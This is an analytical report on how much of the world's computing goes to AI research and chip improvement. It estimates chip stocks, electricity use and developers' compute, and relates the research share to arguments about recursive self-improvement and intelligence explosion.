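# How much of the world's computing goes to improving AI and chips, and what that share means for recursive self-improvement

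## What counts as computing that improves AI or hardware

Compute is the capacity of computers to carry out calculations, or the amount of calculation they do. It is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that develop AI use it to build their models and then run them for customers. Most of the world's computers do other work, such as streaming video, rendering games and keeping accounts. The share of compute that goes to improving AI, or the chips AI runs on, matters for forecasts of how fast AI will advance, because AI systems have begun to do some of the improving themselves.

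AI calculations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, and AI chips are processors that specialise in doing thousands of these calculations at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, covers chips from Nvidia, Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia), AMD (Instinct) and Huawei (Ascend), which together supply the large majority of AI computing capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead counts any processor with at least about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and about a fifth of its speed per unit of chip area. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The H100 is rated at about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are coarse but precise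 enough for much AI work.

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over many passes through data until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, images or actions. Before the final training run, which produces the released version, a developer runs many experiments, generates data and trains versions it never releases. Epoch AI lists research and training separately. Here "research compute" means both, plus the computing that AI agents (models that act for long stretches without a person's direction) use to do research.

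Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in its essay *When AI builds itself* for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says today's systems fall short of that. Three feedback loops could drive the process. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms used to train and run AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods, so that each chip does more. In the chip-production loop, AI helps make more chips.

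### Five uses of computing

Sorted by purpose, computing has five uses:

- Improving AI: research compute, whether at a large developer, a start-up or a university.
- Improving chips: simulating and checking new designs, working out better manufacturing methods, and running any AI models that help with either.
- AI services: inference for businesses and consumers, as in chatbots, coding tools and image generators.
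- Advertising and recommendation: training and running recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos or advertisements a user sees.
- Everything else: games, video, ordinary business software, phones, weather forecasts.

Neither the type of chip nor its owner shows whether computing goes to improving AI or hardware. The same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run experiments at night. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their AI chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), while many of the chips Google owns are unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them elsewhere in the company. Counting by owner would therefore attribute some of Anthropic's research to Google and count chips that run Google's other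 products as DeepMind's.

### Cases that cross the lines

An AI agent writing code inside an AI company is doing inference, but if the code goes into an experiment or a training run, the computing counts as research because we classify it by purpose. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. In one project, a group of agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. All of that compute counts as research. The 80% is harder to classify, because a company's codebase also includes its billing system and customer app, and an agent that fixes those is not improving AI.

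Training also includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program rewards the good ones, much of the computing goes to making the attempts. Counting all inference as serving customers would miss both the inference used by research agents and the inference used in training.

When one AI developer sells its coding assistant to a rival that uses it to build models, the computing is a service in the seller's own count but research in a worldwide count. Adding up each company's research compute therefore gives a total that is somewhat too low, and the gap grows as developers rely more on each other's tools. If a bank uses the same assistant to maintain its payment software, the computing is an AI service in both counts.

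Customer use can also yield training data. A developer can see from a conversation where the model failed, and may later train on it if the developer's terms allow. The computing that produced the conversation still counts as a service, since the company would have supplied it anyway; only the later sifting and training count as research. This rule is workable, but if AI systems come to need data that only real use can supply, the research share will leave out much of the computing that improves them.

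Research on recommender systems counts here as advertising and recommendation, even though it is AI research, because a better recommender does not write code or design chips and so does not help make the next recommender. Some of this research also improves other AI, as when engineers find a way to train any large model faster, but nobody can tell how much from a count of chips.

Computing used to play games belongs under "everything else", even though spending on games has helped improve AI. Nvidia made its name with graphics processors for games, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the present wave of AI. Gamers had paid for the development of those cards. But this report classifies computing by its present use, and a card running a game isn't improving AI or hardware. Definitions based on performance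 can wrongly include gaming cards, since Nvidia's best ones since 2022 are fast enough to pass AI 2027's test. Epoch AI avoids this by counting only dedicated AI products.

### The share as a product of three fractions

No one measures the world's research compute directly. It can be built up from three fractions:

world research share = (AI chips' part of all computing) × (developers' part of AI chips) × (research part of developers' compute)

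"Developers" here means frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's estimates cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

The share of computing that goes to improving AI depends on the denominator. In a hypothetical example, AI chips make up 50% of all computing, AI developers use 40% of those chips, and research takes 50% of what the developers use. Research then takes half of the developers' compute, a fifth of all AI chips, and a tenth of the world's computing (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10).

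The product omits research at universities, smaller companies and developers outside the five, including the Chinese laboratories. It also omits research run on ordinary processors, which prepare data and run the test programs that agents practise on, and computing for chip design, which must be estimated separately and added. All these omissions lower the result. The three fractions must also refer to the same date and use the same unit, and published figures often do neither.

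### Which unit

The most common unit for AI chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

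This is a rated speed from the maker's data sheet, and chips in use fall short of it. The fraction they reach, called utilisation, varies with the job. In inference especially, chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. For this reason, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips. Comparing chips by 8-bit operations also overstates the advantage of AI chips over ordinary processors, which mostly handle longer numbers and spend much of their time on work other than arithmetic.

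AI computing can also be measured by the electricity it uses. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and their power draw at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's. That is very roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a developer with the newest chips has a larger share of the total rated speed of the world's AI chips than of the electricity they use.

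The table uses an imaginary world to show how much the answer can change with the unit of measurement. This world has 1,000 units of rated speed, 500 in AI chips and 500 in ordinary computers, and 100 of the AI units are used for research. The table's other assumptions are also invented, though their direction is realistic.

| Unit | Assumption | Research | All computing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
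| Rated speed | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Operations done | Research chips reach 40% of rated speed, other AI chips 20%, ordinary computers 10% | 40 | 170 | 24% |
| Electricity | Ordinary computers draw four times as much per unit of rated speed | 100 | 2,500 | 4% |
| Money | Ordinary computers cost nine times as much per unit of rated speed | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

The share runs from 2% to 24% depending on how computing is measured, even for the same machines doing the same work. Counting the operations performed comes closest to measuring what an experiment uses, but outsiders can seldom observe that count. Companies budget in money and sometimes disclose their spending, but prices include the profits of the chip maker and the cloud company. Rated speed is a compromise, though it isn't independent of the other measures. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI frequently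 estimates rated speed from a developer's power capacity or spending.

### The share as a rate of reinvestment

The reason to want this number comes from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine able to surpass any human intellect could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts this as a question about investment. The key issue is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more able a system becomes to improve itself when it puts computing power or better algorithms into that work.

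Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. When a neutron splits an atom, more neutrons are released. Some of them hit other atoms and some escape the pile. The pile's multiplication factor, k, is in effect the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Adding bricks raised k because it gave each neutron more chances to hit an atom before escaping.

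So k depends on how many neutrons each fission yields and how many of them stay in the pile. Yudkowsky's paper is mostly about yield. The share of computing that goes to research corresponds to the fraction of neutrons that stay in. Suppose a unit of computing in research adds three units' worth of capability in a year, through better algorithms or better chips. If a tenth of all computing goes to research, the total grows by 0.1 × 3, or 30% a year, and if a fifth does, it grows by 60%. The share then works like a savings rate in economics, because growth is proportional to it.

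That simple proportion holds only if the yield stays constant, and people disagree about whether it would. In the case that Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", returns grow with the logarithm of the work. An effort of 1,000 units yields about 6.908, reinvesting that gain raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add hardly anything. No research share, however large, could sustain growth in this case. In the "combustion" case, AI behaves much as the world economy has, with k slightly above one and growth that gradually speeds up. In the "explosion" case, which Yudkowsky defended, k is well above one. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, had already pointed out in 2010 that Intel used its faster chips to design still faster ones, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. The example shows that a feedback loop can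 run for decades without producing runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Intel's computers only assisted its engineers and could not replace them.

Timing matters as well as yield. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons k would have been 0.9946, below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining reaction, so the reaction depended on them and took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applies the distinction to AI, where prompt reinvestment is the kind that needs no new chip factories. Better algorithms can run on existing chips. A later model of AI takeoff from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation,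 captures this with "effective compute", the product of software quality and physical compute. If one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, each existing chip has in effect become ten. A new chip design or factory takes far longer to have an effect. Computing that improves AI therefore needs to be counted separately from computing that improves chips, even where the amounts are equal.

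The comparison with escaping neutrons fails for computing that serves customers. A neutron that leaves the pile is lost, but customers pay, and the developer can spend the money on more chips. Yudkowsky's working notion of self-improvement included an AI that earns money to buy more server time, as well as one that builds a better chip factory. Computing that serves customers can therefore also contribute to self-improvement, though later and through revenue. The research share measures only the computing that contributes directly.

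## How much computing the world has, and in which machines

No one keeps a register of the world's computers. The best-known attempt to count them is *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which found that the capacity of general-purpose computers was growing by 58% a year. By 2007 that capacity had reached 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, according to The Kurzweil Library's summary of the study (2011).

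Projecting that figure forward gives very different totals depending on the growth rate assumed. Grace (2016), writing for the research project AI Impacts, noted that specialised processors such as graphics chips already made up the vast majority of capacity in the study and were growing by 86% a year. But AI Impacts' own estimate of the world's hardware implied growth of 25% a year or less after 2007, and Grace had no firm explanation for the slowdown. Over the 18 years to 2025, growth of 58% a year multiplies capacity by about 3,800 and growth of 25% by about 56, so a current total has to come from counting machines.

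Since 2007, billions of people have started carrying phones with graphics processors, and companies have filled data centres with AI chips, which hardly existed then. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, the AI chips sold in 2022, excluding most of Google's, add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million.

### AI chips

AI chips are easier to count than other computers because a few companies design nearly all of them, and most of those companies publish accounts. Nvidia, the largest, rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia's data-centre division took in $115.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, or $102.3 billion without networking equipment. Epoch subtracts a few per cent more for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors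 each quarter, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For July to September 2024 this gives about 790,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

Prices are the least certain part of the estimate. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some buyers paid for whole servers. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which were about 8% too high and 15% too low. That is good accuracy for a method that relies on financial accounts and press reports.

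The evidence for other designers is weaker. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the factory. It then estimates a price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the parts. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. The upper end of most of Epoch AI's intervals is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this matters little because most of the stock is less than two years old.

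Some of the chips sold have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running at that date if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. The gap is this large because the stock tripled during 2025.

The evidence on the delay is patchy. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But a chip maker can record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, well before a cloud company receives them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that overheating racks held up many Blackwell systems for months in early 2025, and it warns against applying one typical delay to every chip. Suppose 20 million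 chips have been sold in total, three times as many as a year earlier. If a third of chips start work at once and the rest sit in storage for a year, about 11 million would be running, compared with fewer than 7 million if every chip were delayed by a year.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds that signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026. Companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and total capacity rose 2.6-fold over the next year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s, a tenth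 of the computing power that all designers had sold by the end of 2025.

### The other machines

Phones are the largest group by number. In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) multiplied each brand's shipments by the average speed of its chips. The approximately 6.2 billion smartphones shipped from 2020 to 2024 had a combined speed of 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP per second, an average of 1.5 trillion per phone. Five years of shipments is a fair estimate of the number of phones in use, though perhaps a little high, because owners have thrown some of these phones away but still use some older ones.

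The table below adds the other machines. Only the rows for phones and AI chips use published counts. The others use assumed round numbers, any of which could be wrong by a factor of two. Existing products give some guidance on speed. *iOS as Acceleration* (2025) lists 0.8 trillion FLOP per second for a desktop processor from 2020 and 2.8 trillion for a basic gaming card from 2019. Newer consoles and cards are several times faster.

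The table has two totals because a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. Graphics mostly need 32-bit numbers. AI chips have special circuits for 8-bit numbers, as do newer phones and gaming cards.

| Machines at the end of 2025 | In use | 32-bit speed each (trillion per second) | 32-bit total (10^21 per second) | 8-bit speed each (trillion per second) | 8-bit total (million H100-equivalents) |
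|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 6.2 billion | 1.5 | 9.3 | 6 | 19 |
| Personal computers | 1.5 billion | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Consoles and graphics cards | 500 million | 6 | 3.0 | 40 | 10 |
| Ordinary servers | 100 million | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 |
| AI chips | 12–16 million H100-equivalents | 59 | 0.7–0.9 | 1,979 | 12–16 |
| Bitcoin mining machines | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | about 15 | | 44–48 |

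The world's phones together can do at least ten times as many 32-bit operations per second as its AI chips, but only roughly as many 8-bit operations, because the H100, an AI chip, is 33 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. The 8-bit figure for phones is a guess at an average. The AI processor in a 2019 iPhone does 5 trillion operations per second and the one in a 2024 iPhone does 35 trillion, while the cheapest phones have no such processor.

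Comparing speeds measured in different number formats can greatly underestimate a supercomputer. El Capitan, the fastest on the June 2025 ranking, contains about 44,000 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit work. It reached 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, and dividing that by an H100's 8-bit speed would make it seem equivalent to only about 880 H100s.

Mining machines get zeros because their circuits can do only one calculation, so they can't train a model or draw a web page. They combine a block of transactions with a trial number, put the result through a fixed formula, and repeat this with new trial numbers until the output is small enough to win a reward in bitcoin. About 5 million machines, each making 200 trillion attempts a second, would account for the network's total of roughly 10^21 attempts a second. Each attempt takes thousands of simple operations,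 so mining would involve at least a hundred times as many raw operations as all AI chips perform.

The table's figure for ordinary servers may be too low, judging by an official count from China. The country's industry ministry counted 280 × 10^18 FLOP per second at the end of 2024, including 90 × 10^18 of AI computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). An earlier Chinese count, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, included servers but not personal computers or phones. If the ministry's count does the same, China's ordinary servers come to 190 × 10^18, almost two-fifths of the table's figure for the world, which is a lot for one country. The ministry's AI figure cannot be in 8-bit operations, because the H800s (a version of the H100 for China) that Nvidia sold in 2023 would alone come to about 230 × 10^18.

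Other estimates of the total are of the same order of magnitude. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) used spending on graphics chips to estimate about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, when there were still few AI chips; the table has 3 × 10^21 for gaming hardware. *The singularity* (2025), a post on the blog oklo.org, guesses that all the world's phones, processors and graphics chips together had the computing capacity of 30 million H100s in mid-2025. AI chips would account for about 12 million of those, leaving 18 million for everything else, compared with 32 million in the table. The post has no breakdown, so the source of the difference is unclear.

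### Why rated speed overstates consumer devices

Most consumer devices do nothing demanding for most of the day. A phone's graphics processor runs at full speed for a few minutes during a game, but it would overheat if it kept going. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, guesses that a twentieth of the world's capacity is in intensive use at any moment. His figure for total capacity, 10^22 operations per second, is too low, since AI chips alone have more than twice that. Still, he is surely right that machines are mostly idle, except for AI chips, which are too expensive to leave idle for long.

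Shen and colleagues see the idle phones as an opportunity, and calculate that about 61,000 recent iPhones could match the 2,048 Nvidia chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They compared 32-bit speeds, but DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Matching the Nvidia chips' 8-bit speed with the phones' graphics processors would take about 2 million phones. Using the phones' separate AI processors would reduce that to about 116,000, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that phone makers have optimised their chips for running models, not training them.

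Even with enough phones, the connections between them are too slow for training, in which chips must repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated for the model. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) puts typical upload speeds for consumer devices at 5 to 10 megabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending one full set of adjustments would take about four hours at the faster speed. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Phones also have too little memory. An iPhone 11 Pro may shut down any app that uses more than about 2 gigabytes, so it would take at least 70 of them just to hold the model. Engineers can compress the adjustments and exchange them less often, and phones can be used while they charge overnight. For now, The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning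 and the World's Total Computing Resources* is probably right to leave consumer devices out of its count because they are too difficult to use together.

A phone can still run a small model for its owner, so the idle capacity is of some use for AI services, but of very little use as research compute.

### Electricity and spending

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, or 42 to 83 TWh, according to TechRadar's *Red flag or red herring?*. AI has grown a great deal since 2024.

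Chip counts give a more recent estimate of electricity use. Epoch AI converts at about 750 to 1,010 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which includes the servers around the chips but not the cooling. At those rates, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need 12 to 21 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 104 to 187 TWh; at 60% of full power, the low end falls to 62 TWh. A year earlier there were a third as many, which would use 35 to 62 TWh at full power, roughly in line with TechRadar's range. The 10 gigawatts that The Decoder reported in January 2026 covers the chips alone. By July 2026, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

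Computers outside data centres use perhaps another 340 TWh. Five million mining machines at 3.5 kilowatts each use about 150 TWh of that, and personal computers use perhaps 120 TWh. The world's 6.2 billion phones lead the table in 32-bit speed but need only about 35 TWh, if each fills a 15-watt-hour battery once a day.

AI chips account for a larger share of spending than of 32-bit speed. Nvidia's data-centre division has brought in over 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. In the fiscal year to January 2025, it brought in $115.3 billion, compared with about $11 billion from gaming. Yet the world's gaming hardware still has more than three times the 32-bit speed of the world's AI chips, because AI companies pay for 8-bit speed, memory and fast connections, which games need much less.

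Nvidia's sales of AI computing hardware averaged $37 billion a quarter from February to October 2025. Including chips from other designers, buyers probably spent about $200 billion on AI chips that year. They spent roughly $780 billion on other computing hardware: $430 billion on phones, $200 billion on personal computers, $100 billion on ordinary servers and $50 billion on games hardware. Much of the price of a phone or laptop pays for the screen, battery and case, so counting only the processors and memory in consumer devices might reduce the $780 billion to about $315 billion.

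### The AI chips' part of the total

The table gives AI chips' share of all computing at the end of 2025. The figures for operations done are based on assumed average speeds over the year of 20 to 40% of rated speed for AI chips and 2 to 5% for all other machines.

| Measure | AI chips | All computing | AI chips' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, 32-bit | 0.7–0.9 × 10^21 FLOP per second | 15 × 10^21 | 5–6% |
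| Rated speed, 8-bit | 12–16 million H100-equivalents | 44–48 million | 27–33% |
| Operations done, 8-bit | 2.4–6.4 million H100-equivalents at full speed | 4–7 million | 60–90% |
| Electricity | 62–187 TWh a year | 775–860 TWh | 8–22% |
| Spending in 2025 | $200 billion | $515–980 billion | 20–40% |

The ranges for rated speed look narrow because they reflect only the installation delay. If phones had twice as much 8-bit capacity, the second row would fall to about 20%. Mixing the formats distorts the shares more, because counting AI chips in 8-bit operations and everything else in 32-bit operations would raise the AI chips' share to between 62 and 69%. Spending covers only one year's purchases, so it favours whatever is growing fastest.

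All these figures are already out of date. If the stock of AI chips has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2026. The number of phones and personal computers changes slowly, so AI chips would then provide about half of the world's rated 8-bit speed.

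## Who uses the AI chips: developers, cloud customers, advertising and recommendation

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but other firms do much of the computing on them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. All but Meta are cloud providers that rent out some of their chips.

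OpenAI and Anthropic are among the cloud companies' largest customers and own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2025, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Renting lets a young company use tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware without buying it, but the long contracts leave it with much of an owner's risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same filing includes plans to spend up to that amount and to set up Anthropic's own data centres.

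Some companies use AI chips and also rent them to others. xAI (now SpaceXAI) built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models before SpaceX acquired the company. Since May 2026 SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google also rents chips to Anthropic. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of 110,000 chips, under a deal that began in October 2026.

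Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. For each frontier developer, it counts every working chip, idle or not, that the developer rents or that a parent company sets aside for it. Its estimates for OpenAI and SpaceXAI rely largely on company disclosures, while those for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend heavily on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips.

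### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in electrical power. Its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later, and 1.9 GW by December 2025. To convert these figures into computing capacity, Epoch AI has to work out what the gigawatts measure, which chips they power, and how much power each chip needs.

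A data centre's power can mean either the electricity its servers and network equipment draw (IT power) or the larger amount that includes cooling and other losses. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. In the other 10% of cases, it divides the figure by a number between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for some error in OpenAI's records. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts.

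OpenAI has not published a list of its chips, but nearly all of them in 2025 came from Nvidia. Because OpenAI rents on long contracts, its old chips stay in use while new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. If Nvidia's sales, measured by the power the chips need, were 60% H100s and 40% older A100s, then 100 megawatts added after that delay would supply 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

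An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed. A megawatt therefore runs about 480 GB200s, which together have the rated speed of about 1,210 H100s. So the longer the installation delay, the fewer Blackwells OpenAI had by December 2025 and the less computing it got from the same electricity.

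Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its assumed range. The median result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 890 per megawatt, and 90% of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The median was about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 384,000 at the end of 2024, so capacity roughly quadrupled each year while power tripled.

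Epoch AI checks this against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI's capacity kept growing, so by December 2025 it was spending well above the year's average rate. Epoch AI estimates the December rate from the growth between the two annual totals and divides it by the rental price of a chip, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

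The median estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 from the power and spending methods differ by only 6%, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI prefers to read the gigawatts as IT power, which excludes cooling, partly because that fits the spending figures better. If the gigawatts included cooling, the power method would give just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The two methods also agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method only 384,000. OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 is therefore better established than its growth that year, which was 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

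Neither method covers the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise the estimates by as much as about 25%. Until 2026 OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from this business and did not pay for the chips. Since April 2026 it has received nothing. Leaving these chips out makes sense for estimating research compute, because OpenAI probably cannot take them from Microsoft's customers to run experiments.

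### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

The main figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo, which told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of Anthropic's power, and Nvidia and Google chips drew the rest. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. The average is about 865, which gives Anthropic an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

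Anthropic's known data centers support a figure of this size. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had another 200,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. However, its spending suggests a lower figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which could explain the gap. Still, the true number could well be nearer 1 million.

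Anthropic's total includes the chips that run its Claude models for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for them. Those chips were roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025. A strict comparison with OpenAI would leave them out.

SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first part of Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells, for a total of 554,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX has stated most of these numbers, and satellite images help date the construction. Allowing for rented chips and a possible early start to the next part of Colossus 2, the median estimate is 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Epoch AI's September announcement gave 615,000.

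### How Google divides its chips

Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said at a conference in March 2026 that about half or just over half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year (transcript, Alphabet 2026). The share in 2025 was also about half. She did not specify whether she was measuring compute by the chips' speed, cost or electricity use.

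Google DeepMind's work falls on both sides of this line. Google Cloud sells the Gemini models to businesses and rents chips to outside customers. The other half of Google's AI compute includes DeepMind's research, the Gemini app for consumers and the AI-written answers in Google Search, but also advertising, YouTube recommendations, translation, maps and self-driving cars. Epoch AI attributes to DeepMind all the computing that runs its models, even where another part of Google manages the product. DeepMind's part of Google's AI compute is then:

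(cloud's part × Gemini's part of cloud) + (the rest × DeepMind's part of the rest)

With the median inputs, DeepMind's share of Google's running capacity is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 46%, with a 90% interval of 32 to 67%. Google had about 3.42 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind had about 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

The 35% and the 57% are informed guesses. Google's cloud half came to perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents at most. Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did and probably used fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents to serve all its customers, so business use of Gemini probably needed no more than that. That puts Gemini's share of the cloud half below about 50%.

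The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because if cloud took half and training took 40%, only 10% would remain for the Gemini app, search, YouTube, advertising and everything else. Alphabet's accounts provide weaker but more consistent evidence. Its "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, cost $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole research budget. Google probably gets more computing for each dollar, because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. This suggests something like 1 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind's research alone, though nobody outside Google knows how much of the $16.76 billion went to salaries.

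At the median inputs, about 1.1 million of Google's H100-equivalents served cloud customers who were not using Gemini. Anthropic was one of these customers, so some of the chips are also counted in Anthropic's total. Another 0.7 million were used for internal work unrelated to DeepMind.

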